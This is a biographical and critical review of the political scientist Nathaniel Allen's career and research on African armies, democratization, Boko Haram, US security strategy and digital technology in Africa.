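# Nathaniel Allen: career and research on African security

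## Education, posts and the move into technology

Nathaniel D.F. Allen, who also publishes as Nate Allen, is an American political scientist who studies African armies, insurgencies and security technology. Allen received a doctorate from Johns Hopkins University in 2018 and since 2019 has taught at the Africa Center for Strategic Studies in Washington, a US Defense Department institution that researches African security and teaches African officers and officials. Allen's early work is mostly about insurgency and civil-military relations, or how political leaders and armed forces share, contest or limit each other's power. Since 2021 Allen has written mostly about cyberattacks, digital surveillance, drones and artificial intelligence in Africa.

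Nearly everything public about this career comes from Allen or from institutions that employed, funded or published Allen. Their pages are decent evidence for titles and dates but much weaker evidence for what Allen actually did in each job, because they are usually written to introduce a speaker or an author.

### Education and first posts

The fullest account of Allen's early years is a one-page biography at the back of the dissertation *Confronting the Janus Face* (2018). Allen majored in political science and public policy at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania and graduated in 2008. Allen spent six months of the degree studying and working in Mali with the US Agency for International Development, then the government's foreign aid agency, and wrote a senior thesis there on how international donors coordinate their aid.

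Allen held two jobs between 2008 and 2012 but gives no separate dates for them. One was with the Foreign Affairs and Armed Services committees of the US House of Representatives. The other was as a research analyst at NORC, a social research organization at the University of Chicago, where Allen evaluated foreign aid programs and spent the last year of that job in Morocco.

From 2012 to 2014 Allen took a master's degree in development studies at Princeton. The State Department work mentioned in later biographies was a student fellowship he held during those years, the Harold W. Rosenthal, at the department's Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations.

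A workshop report on "Track II" diplomacy in the Middle East, meaning unofficial talks between people from opposing sides, also dates from Allen's Princeton years. He returned to the subject in 2017 with "Process Peace: A New Evaluation Framework for International Diplomacy", an article in *International Negotiation*. Its title suggests that the article combined the diplomacy of the Princeton report with the evaluation work of his NORC years, and dealt with how to judge whether a diplomatic effort has succeeded. No later title in the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' list of his publications refers to evaluating diplomacy.

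Allen began a doctorate in international relations and African studies in 2014 at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. The dissertation examined how the way dictators organize their armies affects the chances of democracy afterward. Peter Lewis supervised it, and the readers included Eliot Cohen and Ambassador Princeton Lyman. Allen also designed and taught an undergraduate course called "The Soldier and the African State". Outside the university, Allen was already writing for policy readers, mainly about Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria.

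The US Institute of Peace, which Congress created to work on preventing and ending conflicts abroad, partly funded the research. Allen was one of its Peace Scholars for 2016–2017. The award is a non-residential fellowship for students writing dissertations on conflict and peacebuilding. Some 265 people held it between 1988 and 2016, according to *Jennings Randolph Peace Scholarship Dissertation Program*, from APSIA, an association of graduate schools of international affairs. Roll Call's *U.S. Military Assistance to Africa Grows*, from September 2016, calls Allen a "Peace Fellow at" the Institute, but the fellowship was not a staff post. American University gave Allen a summer grant for fieldwork in Nigeria, and Johns Hopkins paid for research in Tunisia.

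Allen later became a policy adviser to the Institute's Task Force on Extremism in Fragile States, which the Institute convened at Congress's request to study how extremism takes hold in weak states. An undated author note from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia lists Allen in this job with a "recently defended" doctorate, which suggests a start around 2018. The Africa Center credits Allen as a contributor to two reports on extremism in fragile states from September 2018.

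### The Africa Center

Congress established and funds the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, according to the Center's *Who We Are*. Its legal basis is section 342 of Title 10 of the US Code, the part of federal law that covers the armed forces, according to the *Africa Center Overview* (2017). The Defense Department has five such regional centers.

In June 1995 the House National Security Committee asked the Defense Department to plan a center that would encourage understanding in Africa of "military matters compatible with democratic principles and civilian control", as quoted in the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *History*. The White House announced the Center in April 1998, modeled on the George C. Marshall Center in Germany, and it formally opened in March 1999. Its first seminar, in Dakar that November, brought together 115 senior officials, officers and civil society representatives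 for two weeks. The Center moved to the National Defense University in Washington in 2004 and added a research section in 2009. Civilian control of armies had been part of the plan for more than twenty years when Allen finished his dissertation on civil-military relations, which made him a natural hire on that subject.

African governments nominate most participants at the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, with support from the local US embassy. According to the Center's *Frequently Asked Questions*, participants include military officers, civilian officials, and people from legislatures, universities, the media and nongovernmental organizations. The Center counts about 7,000 former participants from all 54 African countries, including nine heads of state and more than 200 ministers and ambassadors. It teaches through seminars in Africa and the United States, which draw on its publications.

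Much of Allen's later work is for people who run or staff security services, so a good deal of it ends in advice. Its publisher is often part of the US Defense Department, which has its own stake in African security. This does not make Allen a spokesperson. In September 2016, still a doctoral candidate, Allen doubted that the US military command for Africa was meeting its longer-term aims and pointed to American partnerships with some of the continent's most repressive governments. Since joining the Center, Allen has sometimes included the usual disclaimer that the views are the author's and not the government's, as at the end of *How Boko Haram Has Regained the Initiative* (2019). The affiliation is still a reason to check Allen's claims about American policy, or about America's rivals in Africa, against work from elsewhere.

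### Joining the faculty and promotion

Allen joined the Africa Center in the second half of 2019, judging by two bylines on the national security site *War on the Rocks*. Allen was still a policy adviser at the Institute of Peace and an adjunct professor at George Washington University when *Can Sudan's Military Be Convinced to Support Democracy?*, written with the political scientist Sharan Grewal, appeared on June 25. By December 24, Allen was an assistant professor of security studies at the Africa Center.

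Allen appears to have been promoted to associate professor between September 2022 and September 2023. Biographies that the Africa Center for Strategic Studies prepared in September 2022 for its seminar for emerging security leaders still list Allen as an assistant professor. The first dated document with the new title is a program biography from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies (2023) for a September event on cyber issues and AI. Two author pages show the new title above earlier dates, but those dates belong to the publications listed there, and the profiles could have been revised later. One is at the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network based in Geneva, above Allen's report *The downsides of digital revolution* (2022), dated December 2, 2022. The other is at Project Syndicate, an opinion service, above an article from May 2023. The undated author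 page at Brookings, the Washington think tank, still has "assistant professor", most likely because nobody has updated it.

Two honorary or part-time affiliations date from the same period. One is a research fellowship at the Security Institute for Governance and Leadership in Africa, part of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, which Project Syndicate describes as "non-resident". Its start date is uncertain, but it probably began before Allen's promotion or close to it, because Stellenbosch University's *Cyber Researchers* lists Allen as an assistant professor and describes Allen's research interests in almost the same words as the September 2022 biography. Allen had an earlier connection to the institute through Noëlle van der Waag-Cowling, the head of its cyber program, who sat on a panel that Allen moderated for the Africa Center in December 2020.

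A reader could most easily confuse Nathaniel Allen with Karen Allen on the Stellenbosch page, since she is also a research fellow at the institute. She is a former BBC foreign correspondent who works on the use of drones by armed groups and consults for the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organization. Articles about African drones by "Allen" may be by either of them.

Allen's second affiliation is a term membership in the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank that offers these fixed-length memberships to younger professionals. The membership appears in his September 2022 biography but not in the December 2020 one, so it probably began between those dates.

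### How technology entered the work

Allen's dissertation is about soldiers and politics, and the articles from 2015 to 2019 deal with Boko Haram, US military aid, extremism and Sudan. Allen's training had no apparent connection to computers. The Africa Center's list has nothing by Allen from 2020, and the first title on cyber matters is "Africa's Evolving Cyber Threats", from January 19, 2021.

Allen's teaching covered technology before the published descriptions of Allen's research did. The biography for a December 2020 panel, in the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Emerging Cyber Dimensions of Africa's Security Landscape*, lists Allen as in charge of two sets of courses, on cybersecurity and on peace support operations, the missions that send troops, police and civilians to contain a conflict or help it end. It gives Allen's research topics as civil-military relations, regional security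 partnerships, counterinsurgency and nonconventional warfare, with no mention of technology. By September 2022, the list of research topics began with cyber issues and emerging technology, civil-military relations had dropped to third, and counterinsurgency was no longer included.

Allen probably took up cybersecurity because of the post. This is an inference, since Allen does not seem to have explained the shift in public, but the job description supports it quite well. In December 2020, Allen's duties included bringing cybersecurity and peace operations into the Center's research as well as its teaching, and the first cyber article followed within weeks. Allen may instead have been given the cyber courses after showing an interest in them, but nothing Allen published before 2021 reflects that interest.

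After that, Allen moved quickly into technology. The Center lists 18 pieces by Allen from January 2021 to November 2024. Judging by their titles, and in one case by the name of the journal, 14 are about digital technology, drones or AI. Two continue the earlier research on armies, one on Sudan and the other on political identity inside armed forces.

The remaining two articles are about peace operations, the other half of the teaching job. "African-Led Peace Operations: A Crucial Tool for Peace and Security" came out in August 2023, and an article on how the UN works with the African Union, the continent's main intergovernmental body, followed in April 2024. The first title defends missions that African organizations run themselves, and the second ties the future of such missions to cooperation between the UN and the African Union. The post was not the only reason Allen wrote about peace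 operations, having argued against a peacekeeper withdrawal from Liberia in May 2016, three years before joining the Center. Although the job description gave the two subjects equal weight, Allen wrote two articles on peace operations in four years and 14 on technology.

ADF, a magazine that the US military's Africa Command publishes for African armed forces, interviewed Allen in March 2026 about *Artificial Intelligence for Africa's Defense Forces* (2026), the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' guide to AI for defense ministries and armies. Allen traced the project to 2023, when ChatGPT and a well-attended webinar set off "a huge spike in interest" among the Center's alumni. Allen had already written about AI in "Artificial Intelligence Creeps onto the African Battlefield", which appeared on a Brookings blog in February 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT's release.

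In the second half of 2023, the Associated Press quoted Allen on the coup in Niger, the BBC on a cyberattack against Kenya's government services portal, and *The Guardian* on AI in Africa.

### Current roles

In February 2025, in biographies for a seminar on AI strategy, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies (2025) still listed Allen as an associate professor overseeing its cyber courses. In March 2026, ADF called Allen faculty lead for Cyber Threats and Strategic Technologies and did not mention peace operations. The Center's programs had changed in a similar direction. In August 2026, its home page listed "Leveraging Strategic Technologies" as a separate program from the one on regional security and crisis response. It is unclear whether Allen has formally given up the peace operations courses.

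The Center's publication list for Allen stops in November 2024, so it omits the recent work on drones, including *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (2025) and a longer paper, *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, which was on the Center's site by late October 2026. The Center also publishes outside scholars, so the longer paper alone does not prove that Allen was still on the faculty that autumn. Allen's last confirmed job title dates from March 2026, and there is no sign of a move since.

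## Statistics and interviews on armies and democracy

Allen's dissertation, *Confronting the Janus Face*, is about why African soldiers sometimes help end a dictatorship, sometimes defend it, and sometimes overthrow the democracy that follows. Allen attributes much of the difference to the dictator's earlier choices about the army.

Scholars already disagreed about whether military rule tends to give way to democracy. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, who study dictatorships worldwide, had found that close to two-thirds of military regimes since 1945 ended in democracy, compared with 40 percent of other dictatorships. Specialists on Africa were more pessimistic. Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle found that 12 of 14 blocked transitions in Africa in the early 1990s were in countries with a history of coups or military rule. Allen thinks both groups are partly right, because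 military regimes often give way to democracy but those democracies tend to be short-lived.

### Three kinds of army

The theory starts from two choices. Officers who seize power can govern as a group or leave government to one person. A ruler can recruit soldiers from across society or fill key posts or units of the security forces with members of the ruler's own ethnic group, a practice called ethnic stacking. These choices create lasting divisions, which Allen argues shape what soldiers do when protests, an economic crisis or foreign pressure threaten the regime.

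In a military regime, a group of officers picks the country's leader and has some say over policy. Only a few officers get political posts, and they want to keep them, while many of the others would rather return to the barracks before politics ruins the army. Under pressure, the army splits, which gives democracy a fair chance. But some of the officers who enjoyed power usually stay in uniform, and they know how to organize a coup. General Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, handed power to civilians in 1964, stayed in the army and took power again in 1965.

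A regime with an ethnic army has a civilian ruler and security forces stacked by ethnicity. "Civilian" here includes an officer who rules alone without answering to other officers, as Omar al-Bashir did in Sudan. In Togo, for example, the army grew from 250 soldiers to 1,200 after the president's assassination in 1963, and 80 percent of the recruits came from northern groups that made up less than a quarter of the population. Officers in such armies stand to lose their jobs, or worse, if another group wins an election, so Allen expects them to unite against democracy.

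Allen argues that the few democracies that follow ethnic armies have a middling chance of survival because their soldiers have never governed. This part of the theory is shaky. The political scientist Kristen Harkness found that when a newly elected leader came from a different ethnic group than the officers the old ruler had recruited, a coup followed within four years in 75 percent of cases. Allen accepts this finding, which means that a democracy's survival depends on the officers' ethnic group keeping a share of power.

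Allen calls an army "representative" when a civilian dictator rules and does not stack it. Its soldiers have little to defend in the regime and often resent the police or militias that the dictator prefers. In Malawi, mid-ranking soldiers attacked the dictator Hastings Banda's militia without waiting for orders, and Banda had to accept multiparty elections. Allen expects these regimes to produce the most democracies and the most durable ones. However, the category is partly a collection of cases that fit nowhere else. It includes Tanzania, where all soldiers had to join the ruling party, which does not fit well with the idea of an army marginalized by politicians.

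### The cross-national test

Allen tested the theory on 92 regime changes or attempted transitions in Africa between 1960 and 2015. The appendix lists 51 countries, a few of which never had a transition. Allen measured whether a democracy followed and how many years it lasted.

Allen measured democracy with Polity IV, a dataset that gives autocracies negative scores and democracies positive ones. He counted a transition as democratic if the country's score rose from below zero to zero or above. He counted it as blocked if the country came out of an interim period with a negative score, or if one dictatorship replaced another.

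Allen took most of the coding of military rule from Geddes and colleagues, extended it to 2015, and always put borderline cases, such as Egypt, in the military group. For ethnic stacking, Allen used Harkness's data, which ended in 2010, and filled the gaps from news reports, archives and other scholars. Stacking was coded as present if the ruler had either reshaped the officer corps along ethnic lines or built a guard or militia of the ruler's own group, and absent otherwise.

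| Type of regime | Cases | Followed by democracy | Average length of that democracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military regime | 35 | 23 (66%) | 8 years |
| Ethnic army | 41 | 7 (17%) | 11 years |
| Representative army | 16 | 13 (81%) | 16 years |

These are raw averages, and they include democracies that still existed when the data ended. Allen then ran regressions to estimate the difference between the types while holding constant factors such as income, oil, colonial history and earlier coups. Regimes with ethnic armies were 47 to 64 percentage points less likely than those with representative armies to end in democracy, depending on the model. Allen puts the 90 percent confidence interval at roughly 30 to 90 points, so ethnic armies are clearly associated with a lower chance of democracy, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

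The evidence on military regimes is much weaker. They were estimated to be between 1 and 28 percentage points less likely than representative armies to allow democracy, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four linear models, at the lenient 10 percent level.

The pattern is different for survival. Allen's results table shows that democracies that followed military rule were 40 to 61 percentage points less likely to last ten years than those that followed representative armies, though the text says 30 to 40. Allen also used a survival model, which accounts for democracies that have not yet ended. In 100,000 simulations from that model, previous military rule reduced a democracy's expected life by nearly 60 years. That figure is unreliable as a forecast because the data cover only 55 years. It is also unclear whether democracies last longer after ethnic armies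 than after military regimes, since one model shows a clear difference (p = 0.002) and another does not (p = 0.69).

A more important limitation is that the percentages describe what happened when a dictatorship fell or came close to it, not how likely it was to fall. In the conclusion, Allen reports that dictatorships with representative armies lasted 35 years on average, those with ethnic armies 22 and military regimes 17. Dividing the share that ended in democracy by these lifespans gives a rough yearly chance of democratization of about 2 percent with a representative army, 4 percent under a military regime and less than 1 percent with an ethnic army. A dictatorship with a representative army is therefore likely to become a democracy once it falls, but it may take a very long time to fall.

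With so few cases, a single coding can affect the results, and some look wrong. The appendix lists Zimbabwe as becoming democratic in 2009, when Robert Mugabe was still president, although Allen elsewhere names Zimbabwe as a country where an ethnic army blocked democracy. It lists Sudan as a military regime from 1986 to 1989, when Sadiq al-Mahdi led a civilian government. It also lists Madagascar as continuously democratic from 1991 and Guinea-Bissau from 2005, though the army helped force out Madagascar's president in 2009 and soldiers staged a coup in Guinea-Bissau in 2012. Both countries' armies count as representative, so these codings inflate that group's average.

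Allen checked the results against a stricter definition of democracy, which removed 18 transitions. Under that definition, ethnic armies were 77 points less likely than representative ones to allow democracy, which is the most robust finding in the dissertation.

The finding is still a correlation. Rulers who expect a revolt may be more likely to stack their armies, and controls for past coups and ethnic diversity only partly account for this. The effect of military rule without stacking can't be determined from the data, because 32 of the 35 military regimes also stacked their armies. Five of the military regimes were in Benin between 1961 and 1972, and these can hardly be treated as independent cases.

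### Nigeria, Tunisia and Sudan

Allen acknowledges that the statistics cannot show whether divisions among soldiers caused these outcomes. He uses case studies of one country for each type to examine that question.

Nigeria is the best of the three case studies. Allen interviewed 47 people there between April and August 2016, including politicians, academics, journalists and at least 18 serving or former soldiers. One of the soldiers was Olusegun Obasanjo, who had ruled both as a general and as an elected president. Allen could also compare different periods in Nigeria's history. The military annulled an election in 1993 but handed over power in 1999, and the democracy that began in 1979 lasted four years, while the one that began in 1999 has survived. These comparisons rule out many explanations based on differences between countries.

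Allen traces Nigeria's 1983 coup to about 30 senior officers who had held high positions in the previous military regime. At least three groups of them plotted separately, merged early that year and waited until after the elections to strike. Most other officers never held political office, though some were tempted. One senior officer told Allen about thinking that "maybe one day I'd be a governor." Hardliners prevailed in 1993, but officers who wanted out of politics were in charge when the dictator Sani Abacha died in 1998.

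The long survival of Nigeria's current democracy is hard to reconcile with the theory. Allen argues that it has lasted because the new government retired officers who had held political posts and made recruitment fairer, and because former generals found that they could pursue power through elections. This is plausible, but Allen devised the explanation to account for an exception, so Nigeria cannot also be used to prove it. The interviews may be biased too, because a Nigerian colonel helped arrange many of those with soldiers, and retired officers have good reason to distinguish professionals like themselves from the plotters.

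In Tunisia, Allen interviewed 21 people, mostly from August to October 2017. About half were retired soldiers, and two veterans' associations helped set up the research. Under the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, officers could not vote or join the ruling party, and the Interior Ministry spied on them. In the uprising of 2010 and 2011, the army refused to attack protesters, and afterward it let civilians organize elections. Allen argues that democracy suited the officers, who hoped for bigger budgets and more independence from the Interior Ministry. Tunisia offers no evidence about the effect of a decision not to stack the army ethnically, because its population is 98 percent Arab and Ben Ali had little ethnic difference to exploit.

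Allen lists no interviews for Sudan. He relied there on published work, which can establish who held the top posts but gives much less insight into why officers stayed loyal. The chapter explains why Bashir's regime survived, and Allen finished it ten months before the regime's own generals removed Bashir.

### Rethinking ethnic stacking

Three journal articles followed. Allen was the sole author of "Authoritarian Armies and Democratizing States", in *Democratization*, and later cited it for the dissertation's point that stacking has different effects in military-led and civilian-led regimes. The other two articles address a problem Allen had raised at the end of the dissertation, that a yes-or-no measure of stacking doesn't distinguish a ruler who favors one group for promotion from one who bars every other group from the army.

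Allen (2019), again writing alone, looked more closely at Sudan. *Unpacking Ethnic Stacking*, a draft from June of that year, distinguished the stacking of senior posts from the stacking of whole units. *Civil Wars* published the article in November as "Interrogating Ethnic Stacking", and the Africa Center for Strategic Studies lists it under that title.

To prevent coups, Bashir forced out as much as a third of the officer corps in his first five years and gave the most sensitive posts to Arabs from along the Nile north of Khartoum, whose three main tribes made up about 5 percent of the population. He did much the same in the Popular Defence Forces, a paramilitary organization that had 150,000 members by 1996, when the army had 80,000. Everyone else could serve in the lower ranks of both forces, and often had to.

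When a rebellion broke out in 2003 in Darfur, in the west, commanders doubted that the army's many ordinary soldiers from the region would fight their own people. The government instead armed local Arab militias, known as the janjaweed, which joined the army in destroying thousands of villages. Allen concludes that stacking at the bottom was a way to wage war cheaply. It also helped Bashir stay in power, because groups fighting each other could not unite against Khartoum.

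The distinction is useful and the evidence for it is quite good, although Allen mostly has to infer the regime's motives from what it did. Some of the recruitment was ethnic but not really stacking as the dissertation defines it. Khartoum paid Nuer and Shilluk fighters in the south, who were not Arab, and Allen writes that rivalry with a rebellious neighbor seems to have mattered more in recruiting militias than shared ethnicity with the ruler.

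In *Unpacking "Stacking"* (2023), Allen and Risa Brooks, a political scientist at Marquette University, broadened the concept further. The article first appeared online in *Armed Forces & Society* in February 2022. Allen and Brooks describe stacking as the over-recruitment, over-representation or over-promotion of certain groups, and they want scholars to count identities other than ethnicity, such as religion. Rulers can combine several identities or create new ones. They can also set members of the favored group against each other, whereas the dissertation describes an ethnic army whose members stick together. Stacking can reduce a leader's control over policy and over who gets what.

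Allen and Brooks propose a research agenda and illustrate it with examples from Africa and the Middle East, but they do not test it. If they are right, the single yes-or-no variable in the dissertation was too crude for its purpose. A better variable would record which ranks and which forces a ruler stacked, and by how much. In his 2019 draft, Allen mentions a dataset on the Middle East that already separates higher ranks from lower ones.

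### What has happened since

Events in Sudan severely tested the theory almost immediately. Bashir's generals removed him in April 2019 after four months of protests, and that August they agreed to share power with civilians. They retook full power in a coup in October 2021. In April 2023 the army went to war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of the janjaweed.

This is a blocked transition by Allen's coding rules, as the theory predicts for an ethnic army. Even the fall of Bashir fits, because Allen had allowed for coups that replace the leader but keep the ruling group. The war fits much less well, because Allen had treated militias and guards as forces that make a regime harder to overthrow, and here one of them tried to defeat the army. The 2022 article's point about rivalry within a favored group fits the war better, since the leaders on both sides were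 Arabs from different parts of the country.

Allen's commentary at the time was cautious. According to the June 2019 draft, the ties between Bashir's group and the security forces would "likely prove challenging to unwind into a stable political settlement." The title of his *War on the Rocks* article with Grewal, from the same month, left open whether the army supported democracy. In *African dictators have been losing power*, Allen and Noyes were more hopeful about the continent as a whole and stressed that soldiers can help democracy by refusing to fire on the public.

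In May 2021, Allen and the scholar Luka Kuol wrote about Sudan's "treacherous path to democracy" in an essay for *The Military and Mass Protests in Africa*, a collection by Harkness, Ghanem and colleagues (2021). In the introduction, Harkness pointed out that soldiers who bring down a dictator gain popularity as well as power, and can use both to shape what comes next. Sudan's coup came less than six months after the essay and showed that Allen was right to worry about the generals.

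Allen's theory does not cover the way Tunisia's democracy ended. In July 2021 the elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament and began to rule by decree, and soldiers kept lawmakers out of the building. As Allen had predicted, the army did not seize power, yet the democracy died after ten years. An army that stays out of politics protects a democracy from military coups, but not from a president who takes power this way. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* reports that military coups ended just over 61 percent of the democracies that died between 1789 and 2008; the rest ended in other ways. Allen claimed only that democracy needs the army's consent, not that this consent is enough to sustain it.

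Nigeria has had elected governments since 1999, more than three times as long as the average democracy lasted after military rule in Allen's data. In 2015 an opposition candidate beat a sitting president there for the first time. Other democracies that followed military regimes have done worse. Of the nine that the appendix lists as surviving in 2016, three have since ended in coups, in Mali (2020), Guinea (2021) and Niger (2023). But of the eleven that followed representative armies, Tunisia's has also ended, and soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025. The numbers are tiny, but representative armies have had a much smaller advantage since 2016 than they had in Allen's data.

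## Case studies of insurgency, foreign partners and digital conflict

Allen's other research on conflict relies on a few wars instead of a dataset. It began with the Boko Haram insurgency and later covered American strategy, foreign technology suppliers, and the use of phones and the internet in war.

### Boko Haram

Allen began publishing on Boko Haram in 2015, the year the group lost nearly all of its territory. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies lists a June article in *Foreign Affairs* called "Down, Not Out" and a September one about how Western governments could help Nigeria if they couldn't give it military assistance.

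Mohammed Yusuf founded Boko Haram in the early 2000s. Before it went to war with the state, the group supported the politician Ali Modu Sheriff, who became governor of Borno, in Nigeria's far northeast. One of Yusuf's followers served as Sheriff's commissioner of religious affairs. In July 2009 police killed hundreds of members and shot Yusuf after taking him from a relative's home. Allen argues that the killings destroyed the group's more moderate ranks and left the more radical Abubakar Shekau in charge, who led it into an insurgency. By 2015 it had kidnapped about 276 girls from the town of Chibok, pledged allegiance to the Islamic State and claimed an area the size of Belgium.

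The violence then fell quickly and was on pace to kill about 3,500 people in 2016, a third of the toll in 2015. In *Charting Boko Haram’s Rapid Decline*, Allen (2016) gave four reasons for the drop, using data from a Johns Hopkins project on violence in Nigeria. Allen was a researcher on the project.

One was that the group never spread far. Nearly three-quarters of the deaths happened in Borno, which has 3 percent of Nigeria's population. Allen suggests that the group's roots in Borno's politics and in the Kanuri ethnic group made it hard to recruit elsewhere. The group also lost local support. Until 2013 it had mostly attacked the security forces and selected officials, but more than three-quarters of incidents in 2014 and 2015 were attacks on civilians. People in the region formed militias, known together as the Civilian Joint Task Force, which knew the terrain and gave the army information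 it had lacked.

Allen also blames the insurgents' strategy. After a government offensive drove them out of Maiduguri, Borno's capital, in 2013, they tried to hold territory as the Islamic State was doing. This left five to ten thousand core members spread over an area larger than Rwanda, among people who mostly resented them. Finally, the Nigerian army got better weapons, supplies and intelligence, and Chad, Cameroon and Niger began to help stop fighters from escaping across the borders.

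The list is sensible, but not every reason on it explains the decline. The failure to spread limited the insurgency from the start, so it can explain why the war wasn't bigger but not why it shrank. The militias formed in mid-2013, before the two worst years. The military campaign fits the timing best, because it improved in early 2015 and the group lost its territory over five months of that year. Allen does not estimate how much each reason contributed, which would be hard to determine from a single case.

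In 2018 Allen drew wider conclusions from the war with Boko Haram in "Unusual Lessons from an Unusual War: Boko Haram and Modern Insurgency", in *The Washington Quarterly*. He describes some unusual features of the war, such as a rebel group that had once been part of a state government's patronage network.

Allen had warned in 2016 that Boko Haram could easily rise again, and by December 2019 it was doing so. The group had split, mainly over the treatment of civilians. Shekau, who led the smaller faction, used methods too brutal even for the Islamic State. The larger faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, concentrated its attacks on soldiers and people who worked with them. It reportedly had up to 5,000 fighters, three times as many as Shekau. In the areas it controlled, it settled disputes, made small loans and provided health care.

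Allen's best evidence for a recovery by the insurgents is their toll on the security forces. They killed 450 security force members in 2014 and 459 in 2018, and caused more than 750 casualties among them in the first eleven months of 2019. The 2019 figure is a large increase, 63 percent above the previous record, though Allen overstates it as "close to double". The increase was not visible in the total death toll because the group was killing fewer civilians.

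The evidence about the group's targets is weaker. For June 2011 to June 2018, the Hudson Institute reports 37,530 deaths in 2,021 incidents from one of the two databases Allen used in 2019, and 34,261 deaths in 3,346 incidents from the other. The death totals are similar, but the databases define incidents differently, which matters because Allen measures the group's turn away from civilians in shares of incidents. The direction of the change is probably right, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

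Allen held the government partly responsible for the insurgents' recovery. The army had withdrawn into fortified "super-camps", which protected soldiers but left much of the countryside to the insurgents. Allen wanted the government to stop declaring victory, give state and local authorities more money and power, and bring more civilians into a coordinated national plan. Local control also has risks. Borno's governor, for example, planned to send up to 10,000 hunters against the insurgents, and Allen doubted that they could succeed where the army had struggled.

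The political scientist Marc-Antoine Pérouse de Montclos argued in 2020 that the military response and local politics did more to keep Boko Haram alive than its ties to the Islamic State did, according to Peace Science Digest's *Military Response to Boko Haram Has Prolonged Conflict in Lake Chad Region*. Allen's 2019 article comes fairly close to this view, whereas the 2016 article gave the army part of the credit for the group's decline.

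### A decade of American strategy

The United States created a permanent military command for Africa in the late 2000s, gave African armies much more aid and began to use drones on the continent. By 2016 it had only one official base there but as many as 60 smaller facilities in 34 countries, according to an article by Allen that Roll Call quoted.

In *Assessing a Decade of U.S. Military Strategy in Africa* (2018), an article in the journal *Orbis*, Allen judged the strategy against the US government's own objectives of neutralizing threats that cross borders and contributing to political stability. Allen concluded that the United States had recently helped contain groups affiliated with al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, but possibly at the expense of the region's long-term security. Allen also recommended ways to help American and African forces fight terrorism while managing the political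 risks.

Those risks come mostly from the choice of partners. Allen criticized American ties to repressive governments in 2016, and in 2019 he wrote articles on reforming US security partnerships and on how states foster violent extremism. If a government's abuses drive people to join insurgents, foreign aid to its army can make the problem worse.

The two objectives are hard to weigh against each other. Researchers can count jihadist attacks every year, but a coup may come long after the training that made it easier, and nobody can be sure the training caused it.

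It is also hard to know how much American forces contributed to containment. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a Washington think tank, found that the rise in terrorist incidents in Africa over the previous decade was very modest excluding Boko Haram and al-Shabaab, the jihadist insurgency in Somalia. Most insurgencies were regional and grew out of local grievances. If so, many might have stayed where they were without American effort. Allen's explanation for why Boko Haram stayed mostly in Borno does not involve the United States.

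Events since 2018 have given Allen's worry about long-term security more weight. Niger, where American forces had a large drone base, had a coup in 2023, and its new rulers made the Americans leave in 2024. This shows how quickly a partnership with an army can lose its value, though it doesn't prove that American aid caused the coup.

### African agency in cyberspace

"New Technology, Old Strategy" starts from African aims, whereas the *Orbis* article judges foreign partnerships by American ones. Allen wrote it with Matthew La Lime, a historian of Africa, and the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published it in April 2024. It examines how African leaders with few cyber capabilities of their own still gain influence, a different focus from that of commentators, who often describe digital technology in Africa as something that China and Russia do to Africans. Its subject is African agency, the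 capacity of African governments and other actors to pursue their own aims in dealings with stronger foreign powers.

The argument has three premises about digital technology:

- It is cheap. A government that can't afford fighter jets can still afford spyware.
- It spreads fast. Private companies sell much of it, so a buyer can usually find another supplier.
- It coerces poorly. A foreign power can use it to steal secrets or spread lies, but a cyberattack will rarely force a government to change its policy.

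Allen and La Lime see these properties as "antecedent conditions", background conditions that strengthen a cause already at work, rather than as the source of a new kind of politics. African leaders have long acquired capabilities from abroad and kept several foreign partners to avoid depending on one. Low prices and many sellers make it easier to acquire capabilities and change partners. Weak coercion makes this safer, because a supplier that can spy on its customer still can't easily give it orders.

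The point about coercion is the most doubtful. A country with one main supplier is also exposed to pressure other than cyberattacks, because the supplier can call in a loan, stop maintaining a network or raise its prices.

Ethiopia is the better of the article's two cases. The Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei built much of its telecommunications network. In reports from 2013 to 2017, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab linked the government to three spyware products, FinFisher and Hacking Team's from Europe and Cyberbit's from Israel. Ethiopia, a poor country with little technology industry of its own, had assembled a surveillance system from competing suppliers, much as the theory predicts.

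The government used this spyware on dissidents and on Ethiopian journalists in the United States. Allen and La Lime's claim is about elites, and it fits Ethiopia's rulers well. But the journalists are African actors too, and surveillance made it harder for them to pursue their own aims. An African government can therefore gain agency in ways that reduce its citizens' agency.

Suppliers of digital infrastructure can also use it to spy. In a November 2024 article for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, Allen describes how network engineers found that systems at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Addis Ababa had been sending data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. The campaign dated back to 2012. China denied spying. The episode fits the claim that digital tools are better for espionage than for coercion, but it also shows that cheap infrastructure can expose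 buyers to serious security risks.

In the same article, Allen listed the five largest providers in each of five layers of technology, from apps to phone companies. Nine of the 25 were American, six Chinese and three African, and Allen concluded that no single actor controls the sector. The method makes the market look more diverse than it is, because it uses undersea cables, where competition is strong, to represent infrastructure. Chinese companies have reportedly built as much as three-quarters of Africa's 3G, 4G and 5G networks, which are harder for a government to replace than an app.

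Libya fits the theory less well. On April 4, 2019, Khalifa Haftar, a general who controlled much of the country, sent his forces to take Tripoli from a UN-backed government. His supporters flooded Facebook with slick videos the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Lawfare names Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia as supporters of his army. Allen and La Lime treat the online campaigns for him as another case of a local leader gaining influence through foreign partners.

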